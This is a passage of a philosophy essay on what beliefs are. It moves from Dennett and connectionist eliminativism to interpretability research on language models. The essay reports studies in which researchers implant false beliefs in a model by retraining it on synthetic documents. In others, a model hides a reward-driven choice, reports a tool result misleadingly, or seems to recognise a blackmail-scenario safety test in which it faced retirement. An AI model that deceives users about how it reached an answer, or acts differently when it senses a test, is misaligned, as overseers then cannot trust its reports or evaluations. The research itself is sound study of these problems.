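Their main argument against the dispositional theory is that a disposition cannot cause behaviour by itself. A fragile glass does not break until something hits it. Similarly, they argue, a disposition to go to the fridge cannot make Nora go there without some mental event, and the best candidate is the activation of a representation. They also cite a card-sorting experiment in which people asked to pick out the spades and clubs were faster and made fewer mistakes than people asked to pick out the cards that were neither diamonds nor hearts,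 although these are the same cards. An inner instruction containing "not" would explain the difference, whereas listing the sorters' dispositions only describes it.

This is good evidence that inner representations help explain behaviour. But Schwitzgebel can accept that Nora's brain contains representations and still deny that her belief is one of them. Similarly, a glass's fragility is its disposition to break, even though the bonds between its molecules explain why it breaks. The card experiment also gives no example of a brain finding that overrules behaviour, because the two groups behaved differently.

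### A brother in Cleveland

In *Brain Writing and Mind Reading*, Dennett (1975) asked whether scientists could ever read people's beliefs in their brains. He imagined Sam, a respected art critic who praises and buys his son's mediocre paintings. Sam may believe they are good, or he may know they are not and be helping his son out of love. In either case, he would insist until he died that they were good. A scientist might seem able to settle the question by learning how Sam's brain records the beliefs he shows openly, and then reading the one he hides.

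Dennett suspected that the idea of such brain writing was incoherent. His best-known reason is that anyone who could read it should also be able to write it. Suppose a surgeon rewires the brain of Tom, an only child, to inscribe the sentence "I have an older brother living in Cleveland." In *Brainstorms* (1981), which includes the 1975 essay, Dennett considers three possible outcomes.

1. Someone at a party asks Tom whether he is an only child, and he mentions his brother in Cleveland. Asked the brother's name, he is baffled. He remembers his childhood and realises that he has no brother.
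2. Tom gives the name and tells stories about growing up together. The surgeon must have implanted many other beliefs and erased some of Tom's old ones.
3. Tom can't answer any questions about his brother. He insists that he is an only child and has an older brother in Cleveland.

Dennett argued that the surgeon does not insert one lasting belief by itself in any of these versions. In the first, the conviction disappears as soon as Tom thinks about it. In the third, Tom repeats a sentence without treating it as something that could be true. In a later video for Big Think, Dennett added that Tom might make up details, perhaps saying that his brother is a taxi driver called Alfonso. But then the surgery would have produced a whole group of beliefs. Dennett concluded that beliefs come in systems, unlike sentences, which someone can write down and store one at a time. He thought a belief is something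 a person has accepted, or at least not rejected, because it fits their other beliefs.

A defender of the language of thought can agree that having a sentence stored in the brain is not enough for belief. On the representational theory, the brain also has to use the sentence in the right way. Dennett required brain writing to have a mechanism that reads it and connects it to action. He gave the example of a line from Chekhov, "Balzac was married in Berditchev", that had stuck in his mind. He would have answered "Berditchev" if someone had offered him $1,000 to say where Balzac was married, but he did not count this as one of his beliefs.

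The defender can also say that Tom did have the belief in the first version, but only for a few seconds. In describing that version, Dennett himself writes of an "induced belief" that can last only a moment once Tom has uncovered it. People often hold a belief briefly and drop it when they remember something that conflicts with it, as when someone wakes up thinking it is Monday.

The choice of a brother also makes the surgery look harder than it need be, because having a brother conflicts with everything Tom remembers about his childhood. If the surgeon had inscribed a belief about something Tom had no opinion on, such as where Balzac was married, Tom might have gone on believing it. He would not need to know the details, just as a man can learn from a lawyer's letter that he has a half-brother in Cleveland without learning the half-brother's name.

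The third version is the hardest for the defender. People can hold contradictory beliefs if they keep them apart, as Lewis did, but Tom states both contradictory claims together. It seems better to say that the surgery gave him a compulsion to repeat a sentence. If so, a scientist who finds a sentence in someone's brain must also find out how the rest of the brain uses it before concluding that the person believes it.

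Dennett also objected that people know too much for a brain to store it all as sentences. He believed that salt is not sugar, that New York is not on the moon, and indefinitely many other things. A brain would need a mechanism to derive most of these beliefs from a smaller store. That mechanism would need information about which sentences to retrieve and what follows from them. If it stored this information as sentences too, it would need a second mechanism to use them, and so on without end. Dennett concluded that brains must store some information in another form. A defender of the view that brains store beliefs as sentences can accept this, since the way a computer is built lets it carry out its most basic instructions without looking up further ones.

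Suppose a scientist had read Sam's last thought, which was that he had fathered a great artist. Dennett pointed out that Sam might have been deceiving himself even then. He distinguished passing judgements like this one from beliefs, which guide what a person does. Dennett doubted that there was any fact about which account of Sam was right if both explained his behaviour equally well. A representationalist would answer that perhaps only one of them described what Sam's brain had stored.

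### Alice's two reasons

Suppose Alice wants to send some e-mails, which she can do from her office. She also wants to talk to her research assistant, who she believes is there. She goes to the office. People ordinarily assume that she may have gone for only one of these reasons, even though she had both.

This example comes from Ramsey, Stich and Garon's *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (1990), which gives a similar one about inference. Inspector Clouseau hears a butler say that he spent the night at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau knows that the hotel is closed and that the train is no longer running. He concludes that the butler is lying, and he may have inferred this from either fact or both.

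Ramsey and colleagues argue that common sense treats beliefs as separate states, each with its own content, that can be active or inactive on a given occasion. They call this assumption propositional modularity. On this view, people can also gain or lose beliefs one at a time. For example, Henry might wake from a nap having forgotten only that his car keys are in the refrigerator. He could not have had that belief without knowing about cars and refrigerators, but he can lose it and keep that knowledge.

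To show how a brain might lack such states, Ramsey and colleagues trained a small neural network, a set of simple units that pass numbers to one another, to judge 16 sentences. They coded each sentence as a string of 16 ones and zeros, eight for the animal and eight for the feature.

| Sentence | Animal | Feature | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs have fur | 11000011 | 00001111 | True |
| Cats have fur | 11001100 | 00001111 | True |
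| Fish have scales | 11110000 | 00110000 | True |
| Fish have fleas | 11110000 | 00111111 | False |

The 16 digits went to four "hidden" units. Each unit multiplied each digit by a number called a weight, then added up the results and another number called a bias. A final unit combined the four outputs in a similar way. A training program adjusted the network's weights and biases, about seventy in all, until the final output was above 0.9 for the ten true sentences and below 0.1 for the six false ones. The network then correctly classified two sentences that were not used in training, "Cats have legs" as true and "Cats have scales" as false.

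The network had clearly stored the information that dogs have fur, but no part of it stored only that. Each weight helped produce the answers to many sentences. Ramsey and colleagues then trained a second network on the same sentences and one more, "Fish have eggs". Its weights differed from the first network's in many places, and nobody could identify the ones that held the extra sentence. It also made no sense to ask whether "Dogs have fur" was active while the network was judging "Dogs have paws", since the network used the same weights for both.

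If Clouseau's brain stored everything in this way, there would be no fact about whether he had used his belief about the hotel or his belief about the train. Ramsey and colleagues concluded that such a brain would contain nothing that fitted the common-sense idea of a belief, so people with such brains would have no beliefs, however much they behaved like believers. They did not claim that human brains are like this, only that beliefs do not exist if human brains are.

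Ramsey and colleagues compared two changes in science. Copernicus showed that people had been badly wrong about the planets, but not that there were no planets. Lavoisier's chemistry led scientists to conclude that phlogiston, the substance that burning things were supposed to give off, did not exist. Ramsey and colleagues thought that beliefs would also turn out not to exist, because the states of the network are so unlike them. They admitted that it is a matter of judgement how different the states must be to justify that conclusion.

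### Must beliefs be separate parts?

Someone who is sure that people act on one reason and not another can reverse the argument and conclude that human brains are not like the network. People also pick up single facts easily. Henry needs to hear only once where his keys are, whereas the researchers trained a new network to add one sentence. Ramsey and colleagues expected Fodor to welcome their argument as a case against such models of the mind.

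Another reply is that the network did store its sentences separately, but not in an obvious way. A word processor may scatter the parts of a sentence across a computer's memory, yet someone who knows the system can delete that sentence without changing the others. Ramsey and colleagues conceded that finding a hidden code like this would seriously undermine their argument, but they saw no reason to expect one.

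Some critics proposed identifying each belief with the pattern of activity that its sentence produces in the four hidden units. However, this pattern lasts only while the network is processing the sentence, whereas a standing belief can last for years. A disposition to produce the pattern would last long enough, but Ramsey and colleagues objected that the network's dispositions all depend on the same weights, so one disposition could not be active while another was idle.

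The most far-reaching reply is that beliefs never had to be separate parts of the brain. According to Jones, Mulaire and Stich's *Staving Off Catastrophe* (1991), even Fodor required only that a psychology preserving belief and desire include states that can be true or false (or, for desires, satisfied or not), that cause things, and that mostly obey the generalisations of common sense. He thought these states were separate inner sentences, but his conditions do not require that. Schwitzgebel goes further by making no commitment about how the brain is organised. On his theory, a person whose brain worked like the network would believe that dogs have fur if she was disposed to act, feel and reason accordingly.

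Ramsey and colleagues quote the philosopher William Lycan, who was willing to find that common sense is wrong about much of what belief is like without concluding that there are no beliefs. They reply that, by this standard, scientists should have said that phlogiston existed and was really oxygen. The comparison is not very persuasive. If people with network brains still went to the fridge when they wanted milk and thought there was some there, we would explain and predict their behaviour by their beliefs. It would be more reasonable to give up the assumption that beliefs are always separately active than to deny that people have beliefs.

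A dispositionalist can keep part of that assumption. Suppose a colleague meets Alice on her way and says that the assistant has gone home. If Alice would turn back, she was going in order to see the assistant. If she would carry on, but would turn back on hearing that the e-mail system was down, she was going in order to send e-mails. The test fails if either reason alone would keep her going, because then she would carry on whichever piece of news she heard. A dispositionalist could look for other signs, such as what Alice was thinking about as she walked, or accept that sometimes there is no fact about which reason she acted on.

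A representationalist can say that there is still a fact about which desire led Alice to go to the office, because only one of the two may have been active in her brain. On this view, two Alices could match in every disposition even though one went because she wanted to send e-mails and the other because she wanted to see her assistant. A brain scan might reveal this difference even if nothing they would say or do could. But both women would have the same beliefs and desires, so the difference would be in why they went to the office.

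## Does looking inside a language model settle what it believes?

Researchers can inspect a large language model, a neural network trained to continue text, far more completely than anyone can inspect a human brain. They can record every number the network computes, change any of them and see how the text it writes changes. They can also restart it after each experiment with no memory of the last one. If inspecting a system's insides is ever enough to find out what it believes, it should be enough for a language model.

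A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each one as a long list of numbers. A series of layers transforms these lists and carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. The numbers the layers compute are called activations. The model then gives every possible next token a probability. For example, "fridge" should get a high probability after "Nora keeps her milk in the", and "piano" a very low one. The model's weights determine what each layer does to its input, and they stay the same across conversations unless someone retrains the model.

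One reason to look inside a language model is that the usual ways of getting honest answers don't work on it. Economists sometimes pay people for accurate forecasts to find out how confident they are. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein 2024) describes a scheme in which someone who gives an event a probability of x receives 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if it happens and 1 − x² dollars if it doesn't. A forecaster who is 70 per cent sure can expect 79 cents on average if she says 0.7, but only 70 cents if she says 1, so she does better by reporting her real confidence. A language model can't receive the money and might not care about it.

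Herrmann and Levinstein added that models offered little behaviour to interpret, since they only produced text. This argument is weaker now than it was in 2024, because models also work as agents that run code or navigate simulated environments. But a model still doesn't have a human body or childhood, so the assumptions people use to interpret each other may not hold for it.

### From active concepts to attitudes

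Lewis wanted to work out Karl's beliefs and desires from physical facts that nobody could collect in full. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a version of this project for machines, which he calls computational interpretation. The interpreter tries to work out a network's propositional attitudes from its structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, along with relevant facts about its environment.

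The practical goal is a thought log, a running record of what a system believes, wants and intends. In Chalmers's sample log from a chess game, the system has the goal of winning, judges with 80 per cent confidence that a certain queen move would win, adopts the goal of making that move, and makes it. No log could be complete, because a system that believes one thing arguably also believes endless trivial consequences of it. Chalmers therefore suggests logging only the active attitudes, or the most important ones. Active attitudes would correspond to activations, while standing beliefs, like Nora's belief about the milk, would have to be stored in the weights.

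Existing methods are better at finding concepts. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic studied its model Claude 3 Sonnet with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that redescribes the model's activations using, in this case, 34 million units, only about 100 of which are active at a time. One unit responded to text about the Golden Gate Bridge and pictures of it. When the researchers boosted that unit, Claude kept talking about the bridge.

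Knowing which concepts are active in a language model doesn't settle what attitudes it has. Chalmers points out that if the concepts of killing and of humans are both active, the model might be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. As with brain decoding, even identifying a whole proposition isn't enough, because a model that represents an earthquake might believe that one has happened or aim to cause one.

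Researchers have made some progress in detecting how a model combines concepts. Chalmers describes a method by Feng and colleagues that detects names and countries in a model's activations and matches each name with a country. It can recover the proposition that Greg lives in Italy, but only because the researchers chose the categories in advance. The method also can't show whether the model believes this about Greg or is just keeping track of what it has read.

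Chalmers is willing to look for "generalized" attitudes to avoid disputes about whether machines have minds. Even a thermostat could have these attitudes, since it represents the room as being at 60 degrees and aims at 70. Looking for them is sensible for engineers who want to predict a system, but a log of such attitudes would not settle whether the system believes things in the sense that Nora does.

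### Four standards for a belief

The first attempts to read beliefs from activations used probes, small classifiers that take activations as input. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes to tell true statements from false ones. Levinstein and Herrmann noticed that the statements contained no negations. When they added sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, about as good as guessing. The probes had evidently detected something that correlated with truth in the original sentences.

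Collin Burns and colleagues tried to avoid using labelled examples by looking for a pattern that gave a statement and its negation opposite values. But other properties besides truth also fit this pattern. If most Westerners believe a statement, they usually don't believe its negation, so a perfectly consistent probe could be tracking popular Western opinion.

After these failures, Herrmann and Levinstein proposed four standards. The more fully an internal state meets them, the more reason we have to treat it as a belief.

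| Standard | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | The probe's readings are mostly true on questions the model should be able to answer |
| Coherence | The readings stay consistent when researchers reword, negate or combine sentences |
| Uniformity | The same way of reading works for different subjects, such as cities and numbers |
| Use | The model relies on the state, as it would on a belief, in producing its output |

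Use is the hardest to test. Testing it is fairly easy in a model trained to play the board game Othello, because researchers know which moves are legal. They decoded which squares held black and white pieces, then changed the activations for one square from black to white. The model then made moves that fit a board with a white piece on that square. What a belief should lead a model to do is less clear, because that depends on the model's goals, and true beliefs are as useful for lying as for giving honest advice. Researchers can still test simple cases. They could shift the model's internal state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false and see whether it starts recommending a newspaper for a walk in the rain.

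Marks and Tegmark found some evidence against uniformity, since the activation pattern for truth seemed to differ even between positive and negative statements about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein describe uniformity as a pragmatic standard that makes beliefs easier to measure. That is a good reason to look for uniform representations, but it doesn't follow that a model without them has no beliefs. Such a model might keep track of the truth differently for different kinds of statements.

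### Teaching a model to bake at 450 degrees

Dennett imagined a surgeon who inscribes a false belief in a man's brain. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tried something similar on a language model, Llama 3.3 70B. They chose 24 false claims, ranging from plausible news to absurdities, including that cakes bake best at 450°F instead of 350°F and that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

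The researchers tried to implant each claim in three ways: by asserting it in a persuasive prompt, by editing the model's weights one sentence at a time, or by retraining the model on 40,000 artificial documents, such as news articles and textbooks, that described a world in which the claim was true. Then they gave the model tasks where the claim was indirectly relevant, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. They also told the model that its training had included a falsehood, and they had a second model argue with it.

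Prompted models used the claims in their work but often gave them up under pressure. Editing the weights worked poorly throughout, and often the model picked up one consequence of a claim but not the others. Retraining on documents worked best: the model applied most of the claims to unfamiliar tasks and defended them in debate, though some of the absurd claims were fragile. In a separate test, a model recognized in its reasoning that 350°F was the common advice but still chose 450°F.

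These results fit Dennett's view that beliefs come in systems, since the documents described a whole world and the edits changed isolated sentences. But a better editing method might do more. The model trained on the gravity claim resembled Martin, who argues for racial equality but crosses the street to avoid men of another race. The model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, yet recognised that law as false when the researchers asked it to criticise a text.

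The researchers also looked inside the model with a probe trained on 200 true and false answers to general knowledge questions. After retraining, the probe usually classified the implanted claim as true and the fact it had replaced as false. But it gave much the same readings when the researchers used only a prompt, even though prompted models often abandoned the claim when challenged. An investigator who had only this probe would have missed how shallow the change from prompting was.

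For a stricter test, Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model. They looked for any weighted sum of its activations that separated the implanted falsehoods from true statements. This worked for most of the falsehoods but often failed for the most plausible ones, missing every one about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about earlier events.

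Slocum and colleagues caution against concluding that the model secretly disbelieved the claims the probes could pick out. Their artificial documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probes may have detected traces of that difference. Similarly, two people can learn the same fact, one from a dull textbook and the other from a startling headline, and remember it differently while both believing it.

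### Putting activations into words

A probe can only detect what researchers trained it to detect. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes a more flexible tool, a language model trained to answer any question about another model's activations. Its answers may be wrong, though, and *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) found that the confidence such oracles state does not reflect the signs of uncertainty inside them. Researchers also have to train an oracle on questions whose answers they already know.

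In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) avoided this requirement by training two models together. A verbalizer describes an activation in English, and a reconstructor uses only the description to rebuild the activation. Training minimizes the average of ‖h − ĥ‖², where h is the original activation and ĥ is the rebuilt one. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, a shorter account of the work, explains that the descriptions are unhelpful at first but become more informative as the reconstructions improve.

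In one experiment, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the system prompt (the model's background instructions) indicated that even numbers would earn a reward. Claude nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, though the reward appeared in the descriptions of its activations. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, converted the change back into activations and added it to Claude's own. Claude became much more likely to give an odd number. Because the edit concerned rewards rather than particular numbers, this is quite good evidence that the descriptions had captured something Claude was using to choose its answer.

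The descriptions also contain mistakes. One cited a historical source that did not appear in the text Claude was reading. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trust general themes more than details, especially themes that recur over several tokens. Training rewards a description for helping to rebuild the activation, whether or not the description is true. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* notes that even a description about dogs produced from a baking recipe might conceivably explain the underlying computation. The two models could in principle have developed a private code, but the reconstructions got only slightly worse when the researchers paraphrased the descriptions or translated them into French. Most of the information therefore seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

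The most important descriptions of a model's activations are the hardest to check. In one safety test, Claude learned that an engineer who was about to retire it was having an affair, and it decided not to blackmail him. Its written reasoning never mentioned a test, but a description of its activations included the claim that the scenario felt constructed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could not check this description against Claude's true belief, which they call unobservable, so they made scenarios more realistic and found that the descriptions mentioned testing less often. Researchers check brain decoders in a similar way, by assuming that people in a given situation will normally think certain things.

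Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, are more willing to call what they decode a belief. They gave models false information, such as that New York is the capital of France, and measured how readily they could decode "Paris" and "New York" from the activations as the model reasoned. By amplifying one of the two, they steered the final answer in 67 to 85 per cent of attempts. This shows that what they decoded influences the answer, but by Chalmers's standard they had decoded concepts, not attitudes. A model might represent New York strongly because it is rejecting the claim that New York is the capital.

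### How a model says it adds

Asking a model what it is thinking is simpler than looking inside it, but its answer may be wrong. In 2025 Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Some pathways in the network estimated the total while others calculated its last digit, 5, and together they produced 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

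Someone who relied on Claude's account would be wrong about its method, but Claude concluded that 36 + 59 = 95 whichever method it used. The example shows that researchers may need to look inside a model to find out how it reaches a conclusion, but not that they need to do so to find out what it believes.

A later example is more like a hidden belief. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 had to use a software tool to do a sum. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions of its activations suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool, and a separate causal analysis of the network supported this. A user would have assumed that the number came from the tool. But someone could have become suspicious without looking inside, by rigging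 the tool to return different numbers and noticing that Claude kept reporting 491.

### Walking into walls

If a model's internal states indicate one thing and its actions another, it is unclear which to trust. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured such mismatches in gpt-oss-20b, which had to cross a small grid, collecting a key and unlocking a door on the way. At each of 3,194 steps, the model received a text map, wrote out some reasoning and chose a direction. Probes estimated where the model was, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. The researchers inferred how much it valued each situation from its moves.

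The belief–action gap is the expected value of the best available move minus the expected value of the move the model made, both calculated using the probabilities from the probes. Suppose the probes give one square a probability of 80 per cent and another 20 per cent. Moving up is worth 1 from the first square and 0 from the second, and moving left is worth the reverse. Moving up then has an expected value of 0.8 and moving left 0.2, so a model that moves left has a gap of 0.6.

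| Measure | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Probe correct about the key | 100% | 89.5% |
| Probe correct about the exact square | 34.8% | 13.1% |
| Probe correct to within one square | 95.5% | 60.8% |
| Average belief–action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |

After reasoning, the model's moves better matched the situation decoded by the probes, even though the probes had become less precise. Sometimes the information was available but did not guide the move. In three cases, the model correctly answered a separate question about whether a wall blocked its way but still chose to walk into it.

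These results don't establish that the model believed one thing and acted on another. The prompt stated whether the model had the key, so the probe's perfect score before reasoning may show only that this information had reached the activations. The inferred values were also unreliable. They predicted 29 per cent of the model's moves in new situations before reasoning and 45 per cent after, compared with 25 per cent for guessing among four directions. Okcu and colleagues also fitted the values separately for the two stages, so the two gaps aren't quite comparable. An apparent failure to act on a belief could be an error in inferring what the model wanted, the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann described. Okcu and colleagues say that their measurements don't identify the cause of each failure.

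The researchers also tried to change the model's choices. When they added a sentence to its reasoning stating that its second choice was correct, it often switched. When they pushed its activations in a direction associated with a particular move, it made that move 3.6 per cent of the time, no more often than after a push in a random direction. But they had chosen activations that indicated how settled the model's choice was, not where it was on the grid, so this result does not show that the model chose without using its position.

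The researchers interrupted the model's reasoning and made it choose at once, and found that it typically settled on a move about halfway through. When it announced a decision in writing, it usually did so hundreds of tokens later. A purely behavioural test therefore revealed something about the model's state that its written reasoning had concealed.

### One number behind sixteen answers

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) study a model's answers rather than its activations. They ask whether a single hidden number, inferred from some of the answers, can predict the others. If it can, they think it is useful to describe the model as having a degree of belief.

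Smolin and Wilder gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas. The models had to judge whether patients needed a test for kidney disease, whether a player was the werewolf in a party game, and how social science experiments had turned out. For each case, they collected sixteen answers, including probabilities and yes-or-no decisions. Many of the decisions were equivalent. For example, testing patients whose chance of disease is above one third amounts to treating a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm, or to taking a bet that wins 2 points if the patient is ill and loses 1 otherwise.

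If z is the hidden degree of belief, between 0 and 1, and P is the chance that the model answers yes, their equation is

ln(P ÷ (1 − P)) = a + b × ln(z ÷ (1 − z))

The numbers a and b can differ between questions but not between cases, and b must be positive, so a higher z always makes "yes" more likely. Without this restriction, a single number with unlimited decimal places could encode any set of answers.

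For the most capable models, the predictions ordered roughly 80 to 95 per cent of pairs of cases correctly, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They also worked well for areas and wordings that Smolin and Wilder had not used to fit the equation. Adding a second hidden number did not detectably improve them. Weaker models were less predictable and often required a higher probability to bet than to make an equivalent decision. For the best models, asking for a probability gave over 90 per cent of the predictive power of all the other answers combined.

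An interpretivist could reasonably conclude that the capable models have beliefs about these cases. Someone who thinks beliefs require a certain kind of processing would not be persuaded, since a lookup table with suitable entries would pass the same test. The hidden number might also measure something other than the model's beliefs, since a model that always answered as it expected a cautious doctor to answer would be just as coherent.

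Smolin and Wilder also asked what holds the belief. They had two models reason about the same case several times, asking for probabilities each time. About half the variation in the probabilities for a case depended on which reasoning the model had just produced. Some beliefs may therefore belong to a model in a particular conversation. Someone who examined only the weights, which are the same in every conversation, would not find them.

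### More than one program fits

Researchers who try to explain a network often look for a simple program that it carries out. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether there is always just one such program. They trained tiny networks on logical tasks, such as deciding whether exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is true. More than one program can do this. One checks whether at least one input is true and whether both are, and answers yes if only the first check holds. Another checks whether only A is true and whether only B is, and answers yes if either check holds.

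| A | B | At least one | Both | Only A | Only B | Exactly one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| True | False | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| False | True | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| False | False | No | No | No | No | No |

Researchers can't distinguish such programs by watching the network's answers, but they can also intervene. They give the network one input, replace some of its activations with those produced by a different input, and see whether the answer changes as the program predicts. Méloux and colleagues tested two candidate programs this way on a network with two hidden layers of three units each. Both programs passed perfectly, each in several parts of the network. The researchers also tried finding a part that could do the task by itself and then interpreting it, but many different parts could do the task, and the activations of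 any one part fitted several interpretations.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a more general result about matching activations to the steps of a program. Under fairly weak assumptions, any network can be matched to any program if the matching can be as complicated as you like. They demonstrated this on untrained language models, which couldn't complete sentences like "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". Sutter and colleagues still matched these models perfectly to a program that could, because they allowed the matching to be so complicated.

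Researchers can prevent this by allowing only linear matchings, which use weighted sums of activations. But that assumes networks store information linearly, and there is evidence that they don't always do so. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow, though they did find that a simpler matching was enough as training went on. This is a reason to take a simple matching more seriously than a complicated one, much as Lewis preferred interpretations that use natural properties, but the network's activations don't determine how simple a matching has to be.

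Neither result directly shows that a model's beliefs are indeterminate in the way Quine thought translations were. The rival programs for the logical task give the same answers, and a network might represent the same facts whichever one it runs, just as Ruth and Simon seem to believe the same thing although they process "if" differently. The results are more troubling for someone who thinks that having a belief depends on running a particular program. Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation may only need to help people predict and control a network. That standard may be enough for engineering, but if two explanations met it equally well and attributed different beliefs to a model, it would not tell us which was right.

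### The same model in two kitchens

Even an agreed account of a model's internals might not reveal what its words refer to. Suppose Nora and her duplicate each tell a chatbot that the milk in their fridge smells sour, and each gets the reply that the milk has probably gone off. If the chatbots are copies of one model, their activations could match exactly. Yet one reply is about Nora's milk and the other about her duplicate's. Exact copies of language models are common, unlike human duplicates, which exist only in philosophers' thought experiments.

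Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, among others, have applied externalism to AI. On their approach, what a system's outputs are about depends partly on its history and its relations to the world and to other speakers, so engineers can't discover it just by examining the computation. Chalmers says that models use a natural language and arguably inherit the meanings of its words. If so, a model trained only on text can refer to water with the word "water", even though it has never seen or drunk any. It would be rather like Burge's patient, who could have thoughts about arthritis because he relied on other people's use of the word.

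Others locate the meaning of a model's words inside it. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill emphasise the roles that concepts play in relation to one another, much as Block's conceptual role theory did. On that view, someone could in principle learn much of what the model's words mean from a record of its computations, without knowing where its training text came from.

Chalmers thinks computational interpretation can cope with externalism in several ways. The interpreter can include facts about the environment in her evidence, or look only for narrow content. If she doesn't know the relevant facts, she can use a description such as "the clear liquid around here" in place of "water". Such a description may be enough to predict what a model will write. But someone would have to know which kitchen the message came from, and smell the milk, to find out whether the model is right that Nora's milk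 has gone off.
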